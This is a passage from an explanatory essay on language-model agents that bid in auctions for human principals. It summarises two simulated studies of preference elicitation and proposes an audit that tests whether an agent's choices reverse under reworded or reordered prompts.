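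With a standard questioning method and no language model, the auction needed about ten questions per person to reach 75% of the best possible total value. Using a model only to choose the questions did no better. The number of questions needed fell to four when the model also estimated the values of bundles the person hadn't priced, and to two when it also began with an open question about the person's preferences.

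Huang and colleagues took two precautions against bad estimates. They cut each one by 25%, because an overestimate can make a person overpay. They also built a hybrid that switches to the standard questions after ten rounds and shrinks the model's estimates by 5% in every later round. After 20 such rounds, an estimate has fallen to 36% of its starting level, and the person's own answers largely determine the result. The hybrid eventually reached the best allocation, although it needed about ten more questions than the standard method to learn a person's values exactly.

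However, the 27 bidders were simulated. GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the people, and the software fixed each person's bundle values in advance and used them to answer every pricing question. The simulated people could never give one answer when choosing and another when pricing, so the experiment did not test how proxies would handle that inconsistency in real principals.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the assignment of university courses. A student writes one description of what they want, and a model uses it to answer about 300 comparisons between timetables. A neural network then learns the student's values from those answers and a standard form. The resulting timetables were worth 19 to 22% more to students than those based on the form alone. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves,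 the gain was 14.2%.

The proxies gave the student's true preference in 72 to 75% of comparisons. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with their training method, the student's true values still fit the noisy answers best as long as accuracy stays above 50%. The practical limit was higher. When they simulated proxies with random errors, 60% accuracy raised the value of a timetable by only 4%, and 55% accuracy lowered it by 14%. Errors caused by wording could do more damage because they push many answers in the same direction, which can reduce accuracy below 50% on a particular kind of comparison.

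These students were simulated too, and every course had unlimited places. The models were also weaker at comparisons that depended on numerical trade-offs, which setting a price requires. Both groups used older models, so current ones may do better.

Choosing the right questions mattered as much as having many answers. Random comparisons raised the value of a timetable by about 10%, while a method that focused on timetables likely to be among the best raised it by 19%. An agent can save its principal's time in the same way, by asking only when the answer could change the result. If one option is worth $9 to $12 to the principal and its rival is worth $7 to $8, the agent doesn't need to ask for more precise values, because the first option is worth more anywhere in those ranges.

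In a clock auction, the agent doesn't need to know the rival's range. If its own range is $6 to $10 and the last rival leaves at $5.50, it wins without having to ask the principal anything. If the price reaches $6, the software can cut the range in half by asking the principal, "Would you still buy this at $8?"

The form of that question matters because people reverse their preferences too. A yes-or-no question at a specific price resembles the decision that the auction will carry out, whereas "What is it worth to you?" invites inflated figures like those people gave Loomes and Pogrebna for long shots. The question should also leave out the model's own estimate, because a principal who reads "we estimate $9.50" may simply adopt it. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people whose choices shift in this way when someone draws their attention to an arbitrary number. If the principal's answers conflict,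 the agent has learned that the range is real and should keep it.

### An audit for a market operator

A market operator can't put every question to every principal, but it can find out in advance which agents need help. The audit below combines the tests described so far. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point but not an established standard.

The operator begins with 40 pairs of offers from its own market. Most should be close enough for a buyer to hesitate. A few more pairs serve as a check, with one offer better in every respect. The operator then writes six versions of the request for each pair:

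- the agent's usual prompt
- a paraphrase of it
- the same facts as a structured record
- the same facts in terms of what could go wrong
- the same choice as part of another task, such as drafting a purchasing report
- the usual prompt with empty praise added to one offer

All six versions contain the same relevant facts, and the operator should confirm that they do before running them. A seventh version describes a principal with different needs, so it should change some rankings.

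Each version of a pair gets 50 calls, 25 in each order, so the first six versions of the 40 main pairs take 12,000 calls. By O'Donoghue and colleagues' test, the model reliably chooses an offer under a given version if it picks that offer in at least 31 of the 50 calls. The operator flags a pair when the model reliably chooses A under one version and B under another. If the model's true rate of choosing A is 70% under one version and 30% under the other, the audit will catch the reversal about 84% of the time.

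With six versions of each pair, a model that was indifferent about all 40 pairs would still produce about three flags by chance. The operator should repeat the two conflicting versions of each flagged pair, with 100 new calls per version, and count a reversal only if each version favors the same option it did before by at least 59 to 41. Chance alone would then produce any confirmed reversals in fewer than 1% of such audits.

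An auction takes prices, so the operator tests valuations as well as choices. It asks for a valuation of each offer under every version and looks for supported reversals between versions, as Ford and colleagues did between types of question. It can then rerun past auctions with the valuations from each version and count how often the winner changes, which also catches harmful shifts that don't reverse a ranking.

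The right response depends on what went wrong.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on the order of the offers | Ask in both orders and treat a disagreement as a tie |
| Valuations move, but past winners stay the same | Allow the agent to bid and keep a record of the range |
| A change of wording reverses a ranking or changes a winner | Fix the prompt before bidding, and refer close cases to the principal |
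| Empty praise reverses a ranking | Set the valuation from a form that contains only facts |
| The ranking ignores a change in the principal's needs, or the model fails the check pairs | Don't let the agent bid without human approval |

An agent can pass all of these tests and still misjudge its principal in the same way every time. To check for that, the operator can ask a sample of principals to choose between some of the same offers, and compare their choices with the agent's under each prompt wording. If the agent's choices match the principals' clearly better under one wording than under the others, that is a good reason to make it the fixed prompt. The principals should answer some questions twice, because their own consistency limits how well an agent can be expected to predict their choices.

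An operator that earns a commission has a reason to prefer the wording that produces the highest bids, so an outside auditor should choose the versions and publish the results. A pass also covers only the offers, prompts and model tested. The operator needs to repeat the audit when a provider updates the model or when sellers start describing their goods differently.
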